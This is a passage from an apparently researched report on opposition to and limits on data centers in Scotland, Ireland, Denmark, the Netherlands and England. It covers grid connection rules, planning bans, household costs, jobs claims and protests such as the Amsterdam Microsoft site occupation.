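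The urgent case was Larbert, near Falkirk, where a decision was due on 4 October. According to the Scottish Greens, the developer wants to build a 300 MW data center with 200 diesel generators beside a care home. In late November the party was still collecting objections for Falkirk Council on its page *Stop Larbert hyperscale data centre* (2026), so the council had probably not decided. The pause may be working there even though it has no legal force.

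Scottish ministers could make a data center moratorium binding in practice. The government has a policy of "no support" for new coal mines and fracking, though there is no outright ban. Any council that wants to approve such a project must first tell ministers, who can take over the application and refuse it. SPICe Spotlight described this as a model for a data center moratorium. Councils have less power to act alone. Edinburgh's officials warned in July that the city couldn't ban applications and that a policy of refusing them all would probably end up in court, Holyrood reported. Ireland instead set its limits through the electricity grid.

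### The Cato campus in Fife

Developers have continued to propose larger projects elsewhere despite the Edinburgh vote. ILI Group wants to build Cato, a 600 MW campus, beside Auchtertool, a village of 600 people in Fife. The site would be larger than the village, according to The Irish Times' *‘People are frightened’* (2026). The buildings would cover 280,000 square meters, or almost 40 football pitches, and rise to 35 meters, about the height of a 12-story apartment block. A castle said to be 1,000 years old might be demolished, though the developer has offered to reuse its brickwork in the campus (DCD's *1,000-year-old Scottish castle could be destroyed*).

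ILI expects Cato to use about 400 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year in an early phase and potentially 4,000 eventually. SPICe Spotlight calculated that the larger amount is 7.7 percent of the electricity Scotland generated in 2024, or the annual use of 1.6 million typical households. Cato is one of three projects that ILI calls "the Stoics". Another, Rufus, near Kilmarnock, would draw up to 540 MW.

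Fife Council has an application for permission in principle for Cato. Ministers ruled on 17 August, the day they recalled the Edinburgh appeal, that Cato needs an environmental impact assessment (DPEA's *EIA-250-002 (Environmental Impact Assessment)* (2026)). An assessment for a project this size could easily take many months, so it may delay Cato more than Parliament's vote does.

Cato is one of many such proposals in Scotland. By July, Action to Protect Rural Scotland had listed 24 hyperscale projects with a combined demand of 6,230 MW, more than one and a half times Scotland's winter peak, which Foxglove puts at 4,000 MW. Most of that demand may never materialize. Computer Weekly cautioned that developers routinely buy land and publicize speculative plans, and that these projects may never get grid connections as large as advertised. At Cato, ILI's first phase would use only a tenth of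 the electricity the company eventually hopes for.

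## Ireland and Denmark: limits set through the electricity grid

Ireland and Denmark have both limited data centers by restricting who may connect to the electricity grid. In November 2021, the Irish energy regulator tightened its rules so much that new data centers effectively couldn't connect around Dublin. It replaced that halt with conditions in December 2025. Denmark's state grid company paused all new connections in March 2026. Since October, a Danish law has put most data centers last in the queue for grid connections.

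### How a grid company stops a data center

A developer first asks the network company for a connection of a stated size, say 100 MW. The company's engineers work out whether the lines, substations and power stations could serve that load when the grid is most strained, typically on a cold, windless winter evening. They subtract capacity already promised to other customers, including those who haven't built anything yet. If too little remains, the company can decline, offer a date years away, or attach conditions, such as requiring the data center to switch to its own generators when supply is tight.

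A regulator can turn these separate answers into a general halt by telling the network companies which offers they may make. The halt applies only to new contracts. Data centers with existing contracts can keep installing computers until they use all the power they reserved, and in Ireland that has turned out to be a lot of power.

### The Dublin halt

Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23 percent in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Urban households used 18 percent in 2025 and rural households 9 percent. The data centers' 7,663 gigawatt-hours equal a constant load of about 875 MW, or five campuses the size of the one Groß-Gerau turned down, running at full capacity. Data centers accounted for about three quarters of the growth in Irish electricity consumption over the decade. These figures are probably slightly low, because some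 data centers generate part of their own power from gas and the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025* covers only electricity metered on the mains network.

Roughly 97 percent of Ireland's data centers are in the wider Dublin area, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans*. In 2021 EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, warned that demand in Dublin was close to the system's physical limits and that blackouts were a real risk. In response, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) directed EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local lines, that November to offer data centers connections only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The criteria included a data center's location and its ability to generate power locally.

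The CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but the criteria were so onerous that they amounted to one in practice, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

Data centers' electricity consumption rose by 91 percent between 2021 and 2025 despite the halt, presumably because companies with older contracts were filling the capacity they had booked. AlgorithmWatch accuses these companies of hoarding capacity, and gives the example of a connection at Castlebaggot in west Dublin that was meant for new housing but went to data centers. The regulator also warned that data center demand could hinder the connection of 550,000 new homes by 2040, and of 680,000 heat pumps and 945,000 electric vehicles by 2030.

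### The rules since December 2025

The new connection policy of 12 December 2025 formally ended the halt. According to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), the policy applies only to data centers, covers all new applications and supersedes the 2021 direction. The network companies must now assess each site's position on the grid instead of judging whole regions as before, so Dublin as a whole is no longer off limits. But a developer who picks a congested part of the city may well still be refused.

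The CRU also set two conditions on energy. The first, on capacity, requires a new data center to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power it wants to draw. That plant must sell into the wholesale market, so it also helps supply homes and businesses. The condition addresses the shortage of power stations but does little to relieve overloaded lines, so location still matters. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the criteria apply to data centers with a connection above 10 MVA, roughly 10 MW.

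The second condition is that the data center must cover at least 80 percent of its annual demand with renewable electricity from additional projects in the Republic of Ireland. Wind and solar farms that have had contracts under state support schemes don't count. Developers have six years to get the renewable projects running if they show the network companies a credible plan.

A 100 MW data center running at full power all year would use 876 gigawatt-hours. The developer would need 100 MW of generators or batteries nearby, plus enough new renewable power to match 80 percent of the data center's annual use. That is about 700 gigawatt-hours a year, which would take nearly 300 MW of wind turbines at typical Irish output. Because the 80 percent is measured over a year, the data center can still run on gas whenever the wind drops.

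Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, seems to have merged the two conditions. In a statement from the Department of Enterprise (2026), he said that all new data centers must generate their own energy on site or nearby and that 80 percent of it must be renewable. Under the regulator's policy, however, the nearby plant can burn gas and the wind farms can be at the other end of the country.

The lawyers O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, describe the policy as replacing a "moratorium style approach" with a structured regime. That seems right, though the effect will not be visible for years. The network companies had until 31 March 2026 just to publish an application process. EirGrid expects data centers to reach 31 percent of national electricity demand by 2034, based on contracts already signed. The forecast may be high, since it put data center use in 2025 at 9.4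 terawatt-hours and the CSO metered only 7.7, although the two figures may not count the same things. Either way, most of the growth in the next few years will come from data centers that did not have to meet the new conditions.

### Grange Castle and Clondalkin

Councils still decide whether to permit the buildings, and they can now cite the shortage of power as a reason to refuse. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council rejected Google's plan to extend its data center campus at Grange Castle, a business park on the western edge of Dublin. The council cited insufficient grid capacity and a lack of significant renewable power on the site. In Groß-Gerau, by contrast, much of the argument was about the town's climate and appearance.

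Equinix, an American data center company, planned to get around the grid problem in nearby Clondalkin by relying on a gas plant, but that project was also refused. Developers around Dublin therefore can't easily use gas plants to avoid the grid shortage, because the plants conflict with the country's climate targets. The 2025 policy doesn't fully resolve this, because planners may still object to gas even though it is an obvious way to meet the first condition.

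Many developers have tried the same route as Equinix. AlgorithmWatch cites research by Hannah Daly, an energy professor at University College Cork, who found seven data center sites with gas connections, four more waiting for one and 22 with planning requests. If all of them ran at full capacity, they would emit up to 16.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is about 30 percent of Ireland's 2023 emissions of roughly 55 million tonnes, not the 68 percent AlgorithmWatch reports. The estimate is an upper limit, since many of the proposed plants may never open and few would run constantly.

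Neither refusal permanently rules out a data center on the site. A developer in Ireland can appeal a council's decision to the national planning body or submit a new application. If Google applied again under the 2025 policy, it would have to supply much more renewable power than before, though that power might not have to come from Grange Castle itself, where the council found too little.

### Do data centers raise household bills?

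Opponents' main evidence on bills is *The Cost of Data Centres*, a modeling study that Friends of the Earth Ireland and the German-based group Beyond Fossil Fuels released in May 2026. It estimates that between 2015 and 2023 data centers cost households €715 million in total, or €360 for the average household. That averages €40 a year, but the yearly cost rose as the data centers grew, and RTÉ's *Data centres a 'strategic opportunity' for Irish economy* put the recent figure at about €90.

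A wholesale electricity market uses the cheapest power stations first, and the most expensive one it needs sets the price for all of them. Data centers add constant demand, so gas plants, which are expensive, set the price more often. The study used grid and price data to estimate how much lower prices would have been without this demand.

The direction of the effect is plausible, and the paper acknowledges that the size depends on its assumptions. The method appears to assume that the same power stations would exist with or without data centers. Without data centers, companies would probably have built fewer wind farms and power stations in Ireland, so prices wouldn't have fallen by as much as the model implies. The period also includes the gas crisis of 2022, when meeting extra demand with gas power was unusually expensive.

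The study's forecasts are even less certain. Data centers would cost a household another €295, €461 or €644 between 2025 and 2034, depending on how fast they grow, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*. Paul Lawless, an opposition member of parliament, told the Dáil, the lower house, that data centers would add €1.4 billion to household bills on the current trajectory. His figure appears to correspond to the highest of the study's three scenarios.

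Lawless also complained that a household pays almost twice as much per unit of electricity as a data center. Part of the gap exists because big customers connect at high voltage and make little use of the local wires that households pay for. But households can fairly complain about the cost of strengthening the grid if data centers are the reason for the work. AlgorithmWatch estimates that grid investment added about €100 to the average family's bills in 2024, but doesn't say how much of that investment was for data centers.

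Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister and finance minister, answered Lawless by warning against making data centers "the bogeyman", according to RTÉ's *Data centres may be leading to higher energy costs for households*. He didn't dispute the €360 figure, but argued that data centers support jobs and tax revenue, and asked what Lawless would cut if that revenue disappeared.

### How many jobs?

Harris took his figures from the Department of Enterprise's *The Value of Data Centres to Ireland*, which the government had commissioned and published about a week after the study on bills. The two sides quote job numbers that differ by a factor of more than 250, mostly because they count different things.

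| Jobs | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| About 3,300 | People employed in operational data centers in 2024 |
| 8,534 | Jobs from operating data centers, in the government's report |
| 19,472 | The same plus construction jobs, 2024 |
| About 94,000 | Jobs that data centers "help secure" |
| About 876,000 | Jobs that "could depend" on data center capacity in Ireland |

The last two figures come from the same report, described in the Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*. The largest figure is almost a third of everyone working in Ireland. The consultants reached it by taking the jobs in whole industries, such as finance and health, and adjusting for how much each industry depends on digital infrastructure. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called this "an absurd argument", and it's hard to disagree, because most hospital staff would keep their jobs if the computers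 their hospital needs were in another country.

Opponents prefer to cite the smallest jobs figure. In *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026), Friends of the Earth Ireland compared the 3,300 jobs, about 0.1 percent of the workforce, with the 23 percent of electricity that data centres use. That comparison leaves out suppliers and builders. The editorial dismissed the construction jobs as temporary and noted a projection that they will fall to zero by 2030. But the projection assumes that nobody signs a new grid contract, which is roughly what would happen under the moratorium that campaigners want.

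The better argument for data centers is probably about tax. In 2023 foreign multinationals paid 88 percent of Ireland's corporation tax, and ten companies paid more than half of that. An industry study quoted by Irish Tech News put investment by the data center industry at €18 billion. According to the study, companies that have to build elsewhere might also move their intellectual property and the taxable profits that come with it. Rosi Leonard, who runs Friends of the Earth Ireland's data center campaign, thinks companies are unlikely to abandon what they have already built. Both could be right, because a company could keep its existing data centers in Dublin and still build its next one in Spain.

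Friends of the Earth Ireland also accused the department of removing key findings from the government's report before publication, citing details that Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament, had obtained.

### The march in Dublin

On 7 November 2026 campaigners marched through central Dublin to the Dáil as part of a Europe-wide day of action. The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026) called the march the first national protest against data centers. Community groups from several counties took part, along with opposition politicians. *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (Conlon, 2026) and the broadcaster RTÉ both put the crowd at about 2,000, but Xinhua's *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026) cited an Irish Times report that put it in the hundreds.

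The marchers complained mostly about energy bills and secrecy. Leonard called on the government to halt new data centers, firmly limit the expansion of existing ones and commission an independent assessment of the risks to energy and water. Limits on existing sites matter because a halt on new contracts alone would not reduce the growth that EirGrid forecasts.

The regulator imposed the Dublin halt because of a warning about blackouts, five years before the first national march, and lifted it before the march took place. This timing makes it hard to attribute the halt to public anger.

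### Denmark's queue

Energinet, the state-owned company that runs Denmark's transmission grid, has a queue of connection requests totaling 57 gigawatts, about eight times the country's electricity use. *Akutplan for elnettet vedtaget* (Gelbjerg-Hansen, 2026), published in the business daily Børsen, reports that some of the largest projects, including data centers, face waits of up to ten years. Much of the queue may be speculative. Henrik Hansen, head of the Danish data center industry association, called it a "fantasy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*.

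Energinet first tried to sort the queue for grid connections itself. On 1 February 2026 it formally dropped the rule of first come, first served, as the law firm Moalem Weitemeyer's *First Come, First Served Is Abolished* (2026) explained to clients. In March it paused all new connections. Computer Weekly reported that the utilities regulator had opened an investigation into whether Energinet's measures were legal, and that the company had no power to favor a hospital over a data center without a law allowing it.

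A new coalition government took office in June and promised one. Parliament passed the emergency plan for the grid on 1 October 2026 with a broad majority, and Energinet has been able to use it since 12 October. It works in three stages:

1. Parliament sets four categories, based on how critical a project is to society and how much it helps the green transition.
2. Energinet and the local network companies place each application in a category.
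3. They give out the available capacity in that order.

Data centers go into the fourth and last category unless they are critical to society, according to B.T.'s *Minister om akutplan* (2026). Projects in the lower ranks can improve their position by being "grid-friendly", meaning willing to cut their demand when the grid is full. Energinet can refuse a data center outright if there isn't enough capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026), published when the bill came out in August. The UK has also reordered its queue, but to give data centers higher priority.

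The parties that voted for the law described it differently in statements collected in Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet's *Bredt flertal har stemt for akutplanen for elnettet* (2026). The left-wing Red–Green Alliance celebrated putting data centers last and Danish homes first. The Conservatives called the law temporary crisis legislation and secured fixed review dates, and the liberal party Venstre insisted that it mustn't become the new normal. Samira Nawa, the climate and energy minister, had said that data centers owned by US tech giants weren't welcome in Denmark.

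Dansk Industri, the main business federation, accepted that some temporary ranking might be necessary but warned against always putting data centers last, according to Eurofound. The federation argued that data centers are critical infrastructure too. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, supported the plan but pointed out that it mainly shares out a scarce resource without addressing why it is scarce. In the most crowded parts of the grid, around Esbjerg and in North Jutland, Energinet has already promised more capacity than its approved plans will deliver, so some projects in higher categories may have to wait as well.

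### Rejection, restriction or rationing

In Bryce's terms, the refusals at Grange Castle and Clondalkin are rejections, while the Irish connection rules and the Danish law are restrictions. The restrictions may have stopped more data centers than any council has, but nobody can say how many, because developers who expect the grid company to refuse them may never apply.

Whether a restriction counts as opposition depends partly on whether it singles out data centers. Denmark's pause in March applied to everyone who wanted a new connection and was ordinary management of a full grid. Its October law ranks projects by type, and some politicians who passed it plainly wanted to keep Big Tech out. Ireland's rules apply only to data centers, but the regulator, the CRU, has a technical reason. It calculated that data centers accounted for 85 percent of the growth in electricity demand between 2015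 and 2023.

Another test is whether the limit would disappear if the grid had spare capacity. Ireland's check on location would matter much less, but the 80 percent renewable requirement would stay because it serves climate policy. In Denmark, the answer may come when the parties review the law, starting in 2027. If Energinet has built enough lines by then and the parties still want data centers last in line, it will be much harder to describe the law as a way to ration grid capacity.

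## The Netherlands: from Meta's abandoned site at Zeewolde to the 2026 protests

The Netherlands began limiting data centers earlier than most of Europe. Amsterdam halted new ones for a year in July 2019, more than two years before the Dublin halt, and the national government banned most hyperscale sites in February 2022. Later that year, Meta gave up its plan to build Europe's largest data center near the town of Zeewolde. Yet in November 2026, police arrested 218 people at a construction site in Amsterdam, where a British developer is building three towers for Microsoft under a permit from 2020.

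### Zeewolde

Zeewolde has 22,000 inhabitants and is surrounded by farmland reclaimed from the sea. Meta wanted to build a data center there on 166 hectares, almost 12 times the area of the Groß-Gerau site. It would have used as much electricity as 460,000 households, according to CoStar's *How a Small Dutch Town Stood Up to Meta*. At typical Dutch consumption, that is a constant load of roughly 150 MW.

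The town council had negotiated with Meta in secret, and residents learned of the plan only on 24 February 2021. They had six weeks to object, which the residents' association Datatruc Zeewolde said was too little time to read thousands of pages. The association also argued that the data center would spoil the horizon, make noise, light up the night and discharge dirty cooling water. The consultancy Arcadis, which studied the likely impact, agreed about the view and the noise. But it expected the water to get cleaner, because the data center's wastewater would replace dirtier runoff from farms.

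The association also objected to how much electricity the data center would use. Zeewolde's province, Flevoland, produces a lot of wind and solar power, and residents feared that Meta's demand would set back the country's energy targets. Arcadis suggested supplying the data center from a new source of green power, which nobody had developed yet.

The council supported the project anyway, but Meta had acquired only about half the site. The central government owned land that the council planned to buy and sell on to Meta. Land van Ons, a cooperative that buys land to protect nature, said it wanted the remaining 80 hectares. It cited a ruling by the country's highest court that public authorities can't negotiate the sale of scarce land with one buyer without letting others bid. In December 2021 the Dutch Senate blocked the sale, saying it wanted a national plan for data centers first.

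Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that opposed the data center, did well in the March 2022 local elections, and Meta paused the project later that month. The company withdrew that summer, saying only that Zeewolde was "not the right investment". The decision surprised the council and Leefbaar Zeewolde's chairman, Tom Zonneveld, who had expected Meta to wait.

The blocked land sale did the most to stop the project. There would have been no sale to block if Meta had already owned the whole site, as Vantage did in Groß-Gerau. The residents deserve some credit, since their campaign helped make Zeewolde a national issue. In December 2021, the government noted in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that members were asking for more national control over data centers, partly because of Zeewolde. But the objections hadn't changed the council's mind, and the elections came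 only after the Senate had acted.

No authority ever refused Meta planning permission, so Zeewolde counts as a rejection only if withdrawals do. Bryce has been unclear about that.

### The national ban and its thresholds

On 16 February 2022, two months after the Senate's vote, the housing minister prohibited new hyperscale data centers in almost the whole country for nine months. The government renewed the prohibition twice, and a permanent rule took effect on 1 January 2024, according to *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen*, the current housing minister's answers to members of parliament (Boekholt-O'Sullivan, 2026).

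The ban covers a data center only if its buildings cover more than 10 hectares and its grid connection is 70 MW or more. Developers can't avoid it by splitting a project into several buildings that work as a single unit, as the law firm CMS explained in *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*. The ban exempts parts of two municipalities, Het Hogeland in the far north and Hollands Kroon in the province of North Holland.

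The ban applies only to projects that exceed both thresholds, which leaves a large gap. Judging by the minister's figures, the area threshold applies to the ground the buildings cover, not their total floor area, so a developer can avoid the ban by building upward. The Microsoft towers in Amsterdam have a 99 MW connection and cover 2.2 hectares. At that density, a developer could put 450 MW on 10 hectares without breaking the rule. The Dutch ban would also have allowed the 213 MW project that Edinburgh refused, since its whole site is under 6 hectares.

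Boekholt-O'Sullivan said that lawmakers had deliberately limited the rule to data centers large in both respects. They wanted to protect scarce land, the landscape and the grid, and Zeewolde would have failed on all three counts. Municipalities and provinces can set stricter rules. The province of Utrecht banned new data centers in 2021, and Leiden, Breda and Westland are working on similar measures, according to Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands*.

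Pieter Grinwis, an MP for the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, has pressed for limits since the Zeewolde dispute. In September 2022 he told parliament that the victory had begun at Zeewolde but there was still a world to win, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Datacenters* (2022). In January 2026 he proposed changing the definition so that the ban would apply to data centers that met either threshold, 10 hectares or 70 MW, rather than both. Mona Keijzer, then the housing minister, said this could be an option but left it to the next government, according to the transcript in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen Grinwis*.

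The next month, Grinwis, Flach and colleagues (2026) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s* to tighten the criteria and report back before the summer recess. They argued that companies were about to build hyperscale data centers in all but name in Amsterdam and Lelystad. The sponsors included members of the farmers' party BBB and the Party for the Animals, which rarely agree about land use. Parliament adopted the motion, but in late August Aerdts (2026) wrote in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over AI-gigafabrieken en de klimaatimpact van grootschalige datacenters* that the thresholds hadn't changed, and promised a national plan in the autumn. On 27 November the government postponed the plan until after the Christmas recess, possibly until shortly before a debate on 21 January, according to 1848.nl's *Verzoek tot omwisseling Commissiedebatten Digitale infrastructuur & economie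 en Digitale Grondrechten* (2026).

Some members want to go further than Grinwis. On 9 November, Beckerman (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters* that the ban also cover smaller data centers and groups of adjacent data centers.

The government has reasons to hesitate over a stricter definition of hyperscale. Aerdts, the state secretary for economic affairs, described data centers as necessary for the country's future income and for reducing its dependence on foreign AI. The government wants private companies to build "AI gigafactories", very large facilities for training and running AI models, and sees its role as helping them find sites, power and permits. A stricter definition could rule out some of the sites it hopes to offer.

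### Amsterdam's own halt

Amsterdam restricted data centers before the national government did, mainly because of the grid. On 12 July 2019 the city council halted data center development for a year while it wrote a policy. It used a preparatory decision, which works much like Groß-Gerau's development freeze. The resulting policy confined new data centers to certain areas and capped their total power, and the city later tightened it. By early 2024 Amsterdam had issued another preparatory decision restricting new projects, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*. By January 2026 the city had a ban on new data centers within its boundaries, according to DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026).

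The Microsoft project went ahead despite all of this. The British company Pure DC is building the €1 billion campus in the city's western port area and has let all of it to Microsoft. Its three towers will be 85 meters high. If they drew their full 99 MW all year, they would use about 0.87 terawatt-hours, the output of 22 large offshore wind turbines. The newspaper NRC compared the demand to that of Haarlem, a city of about 160,000 people. A later DutchNews.nl article, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026), reported that NRC had compared the demand to that of all of Amsterdam, which must be a mistake.

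The order of events explains a good deal:

| Date | Limits on data centers | The Microsoft site |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | Plans begin |
| July 2019 | Amsterdam's one-year halt starts | |
| December 2019 | | Application for a building permit |
| November 2020 | | City grants the building permit |
| February 2022 | National ban starts | |
| April 2022 | | Application for environmental permits |
| April 2024 | Grid companies start to rank requests by social priority | |
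| July 2025 | | Province grants the environmental permits |

The application for the building permit was submitted during the city's halt, and the city approved it about four months after the halt expired. DutchNews.nl reported that the project could go ahead because its plans dated from 2016. The city may have reasoned the same way, but in the answers, Boekholt-O'Sullivan mentions only that officials tested the application against the zoning plan of the time.

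When NRC reported in January 2026 that Microsoft would be the only tenant, members of parliament from left to right were angry. Grinwis compared the three towers to tax avoidance, within the letter of the law but against its spirit, and accused the developers of cutting one data center into three. The province of North Holland gave this charge some support by arguing that three separate data centers don't meet the definition of a hyperscale. But Boekholt-O'Sullivan explained that the towers' combined area is far below 10 hectares, so the ban wouldn't cover them even if they counted as one data center and Pure DC applied today. Splitting the project therefore made no difference to the ban, though Grinwis was right that the law doesn't cover a building of this kind.

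Pure DC also contracted its grid capacity before the network companies declared the area congested and started a waiting list. The priority rules of April 2024 put new housing ahead of commercial data centers but don't affect existing contracts. Boekholt-O'Sullivan acknowledged that the project would leave less space and power for other uses. City officials said in late 2025 that the shortage of grid capacity threatened plans for 30,000 homes and 50 schools. Fahid Minhas, director of the property developers' association Neprom, found it galling that the towers are going up where the city has planned 40,000 to 70,000 homes, according to an article by the real estate agents' association NVM.

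Five civil society groups, including the digital rights organization Bits of Freedom, had asked the authorities in December 2025 to reconsider. They argued that it should be possible to revisit an old decision in a well-functioning democracy. Keijzer replied to similar demands in parliament that permit holders must be able to rely on their permits, and that the state would owe compensation if it took one away. She called an outside legal review a waste of time and money. Her successor knew of no way to revoke the permits unless new environmental law applied, and saw no reason to meet the groups herself. An appeal against the environmental permits was still pending in April 2026.

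### The occupation of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 protesters occupied the construction site. They used ladders to climb the fence and cut a hole in it, and some climbed the scaffolding and a crane, where they hung a banner against AI, according to Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). The mayor had banned the protest, and riot police used batons and pepper spray. No one was working on the site that day. Dozens of activists had already occupied and blockaded the site in June.

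The climate and justice group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") organized the protest, which coincided with demonstrations in other European countries. Extinction Rebellion and pro-Palestinian activists joined. Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas said that nobody needed the data center and that it would serve only "AI slop", warfare and surveillance, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026). He promised more protests until construction stops. These complaints differ from those of residents in Zeewolde, since a lower building or cleaner cooling water would do little to satisfy someone who objects to what the computers are for.

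The pro-Palestinian protesters objected to Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military, to which the company has acknowledged selling cloud services. Boekholt-O'Sullivan had told parliament in April that Microsoft had stopped one such service in September 2025, after reports that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Dutch servers. She thought the new data center was unlikely to be used that way, but admitted that the government didn't know what Microsoft would store there and couldn't require the company to tell it.

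Police arrested 218 people and had released all of them by the next afternoon, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). Police accused the protesters of entering by force and causing damage, and said some were carrying items probably stolen from the site. The data center is filing a criminal complaint for trespass, vandalism and burglary. Microsoft said it respected people's right to express their views peacefully but did not condone unlawful or dangerous actions.

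The 218 arrests are better evidence of how fierce the opposition is than most council votes are. But the occupation changed no permit, so it doesn't belong in a list of rejections.

### What the early limits changed

The limits probably reduced building in Amsterdam. At the end of 2025 the Amsterdam market had 852 MW of data centers in operation, 182 MW under construction and another 250 MW planned, according to TechCentral.ie's *European data centres face tighter regulation and limited space* (2026). Its pipeline was therefore about half its operating capacity, while the pipeline across Europe, the Middle East and Africa was larger than the region's operating capacity. TechCentral.ie attributed Amsterdam's lag mainly to the 2019 halt, tighter regulation and political pressure. The crowded grid would have slowed the city's growth anyway, so the limits can't account for the whole difference.

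Developers are adding six server farms to the ten already in the Wieringermeer, a polder in the part of Hollands Kroon exempt from the ban. The ban presumably encouraged this, though the area was attracting data centers before 2022. Smaller data centers haven't spread out much. IO+'s *Experts warn* cites a finding by the news site NU.nl that they will keep growing in number outside the two exempt regions, mostly in places that already have many. Companies want good connections between their sites, and North Holland's strategy steers new data centers into existing clusters, particularly around Amsterdam.

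Projects with permits went ahead. In March 2026 the Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, expected at least seven more hyperscale data centers, most with permits already. Techzine reported that all seven were under construction. Four are in Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, where residents are fighting data centers next to their homes. The government's list exempts only the two northern municipalities from the ban, although Techzine and IO+'s *Construction of mega data centers continues despite opposition* (2026) both describe the Schiphol area as exempt too. More likely, these projects have older permits or fall below one of the thresholds, since the industry uses "hyperscale" more loosely than the law does.

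The association's chairman, Stijn Grove, defends the seven projects by arguing that large data centers use less energy and land than the many small ones the country would otherwise need. That argument is reasonable if demand is fixed, but weaker if companies build more because they can. Data centers use about 5 percent of the country's electricity, far below Ireland's 23 percent, but grid operators expect the share to double in the coming years.

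North Holland was still granting permits in the summer of 2026, when it approved two EdgeConneX data centers in Schiphol-Rijk after receiving objections to both, according to notices from the regional permit agency (Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, *Vergunning verleend*, 2026). In July, Switch Datacenters took a first step toward building in Uithoorn, south of Amsterdam, in an area with a halt on data centers. It signed an agreement with the municipality, dozens of greenhouse growers and the grid company Liander as part of a plan to make the area greener (van der Beek, *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan*, 2026).

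Developers are still interested in the Netherlands. In October the broadcaster NOS reported that data centers accounted for a third of the power requested from the grid, enough for 15 million households (cited in Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Dassen over het NOS-bericht*). The country has only about 8.5 million households, so much of this demand is probably as speculative as the demand in Denmark's queue.

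## England: ministers overrule councils, and campaigners go to court

In England, ministers have approved several large data centers that local councils had refused. At Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire, a minister overruled the council in May 2025, and the permission still stands. At Iver in Buckinghamshire, ministers approved a 90 MW project in July 2025 but conceded six months later that their decision was legally flawed. Since January 2026, developers have been able to ask ministers to decide on a project from the start, instead of the council.

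### How a minister takes over a planning decision

The local council normally decides planning applications in England. If it refuses one, the developer can appeal, and an independent planning inspector usually decides the appeal. Ministers can step in by "calling in" an application before the council decides it, or by "recovering" an appeal after a refusal. Three Rivers District Council's *Government 'recovered' Abbots Langley data centre planning appeal* (2024) explains that in a recovered appeal the inspector still holds a public inquiry but only makes a recommendation, and the Secretary of State decides. Ministers recovered the appeals at Abbots Langley and Iver, though campaigners and the press sometimes describe the projects as "called in". Scottish ministers used an equivalent power when they recalled the Edinburgh appeal.

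Opponents have six weeks to challenge a minister's decision in the High Court, but only on legal grounds, so the judge can't rule on whether a field should be built on. If the challenge succeeds, the court normally quashes (cancels) the permission, and the minister has to decide the appeal again but can reach the same decision.

### Abbots Langley

In June 2023 the developer Greystoke Land applied to build a data center on farmland beside the M25, London's orbital motorway. It planned two buildings up to 20 meters high, with 84,000 square meters of floor space, and a country park on a second site. Three Rivers District Council refused the application. According to Construction Management's *Government approves plans for controversial data centre*, the council objected to the effect on the landscape and found that Greystoke had not shown "very special circumstances" for building in the Green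 Belt.

The Green Belt is a ring of land around a city where national policy discourages building, mainly to stop the city from sprawling and neighboring towns from merging. The land doesn't have to be beautiful, and some of it is old landfill. Under the traditional rule, most new building there counts as "inappropriate", so the developer has to show "very special circumstances", meaning benefits that clearly outweigh the harm to the Green Belt and any other harm.

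Ministers recovered the appeal on 8 July 2024, four days after Labour won the general election. An inspector held a six-day inquiry in October. In December, while the appeal was still undecided, the government rewrote its national planning policy. It told councils to identify sites for data centers and created a category called "grey belt", for Green Belt land that doesn't contribute strongly to checking sprawl, keeping towns apart or protecting the setting of historic towns. The test omits another official purpose of the Green Belt, protecting the countryside, so an open field can be grey belt. A developer can build on such land without showing very special circumstances if there is an unmet need for the project, the location is sustainable, and the rest of the area's Green Belt would still serve its purposes.

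Baroness Taylor, a junior housing minister, approved the data center on 12 May 2025 on behalf of Angela Rayner, then the Secretary of State, as the inspector had recommended. Her reasons appear in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Appeal made by Greystoke Land Ltd, land off Bedmond Road, Abbots Langley* (2025). She classed the site as grey belt, partly because the motorway and a road already hem it in. At the inquiry, the council had agreed that the site did nothing to keep towns apart. After the government issued new guidance in February 2025, the council argued that the site contributed strongly to the gap between Watford and Hemel Hempstead, but Taylor didn't accept this.

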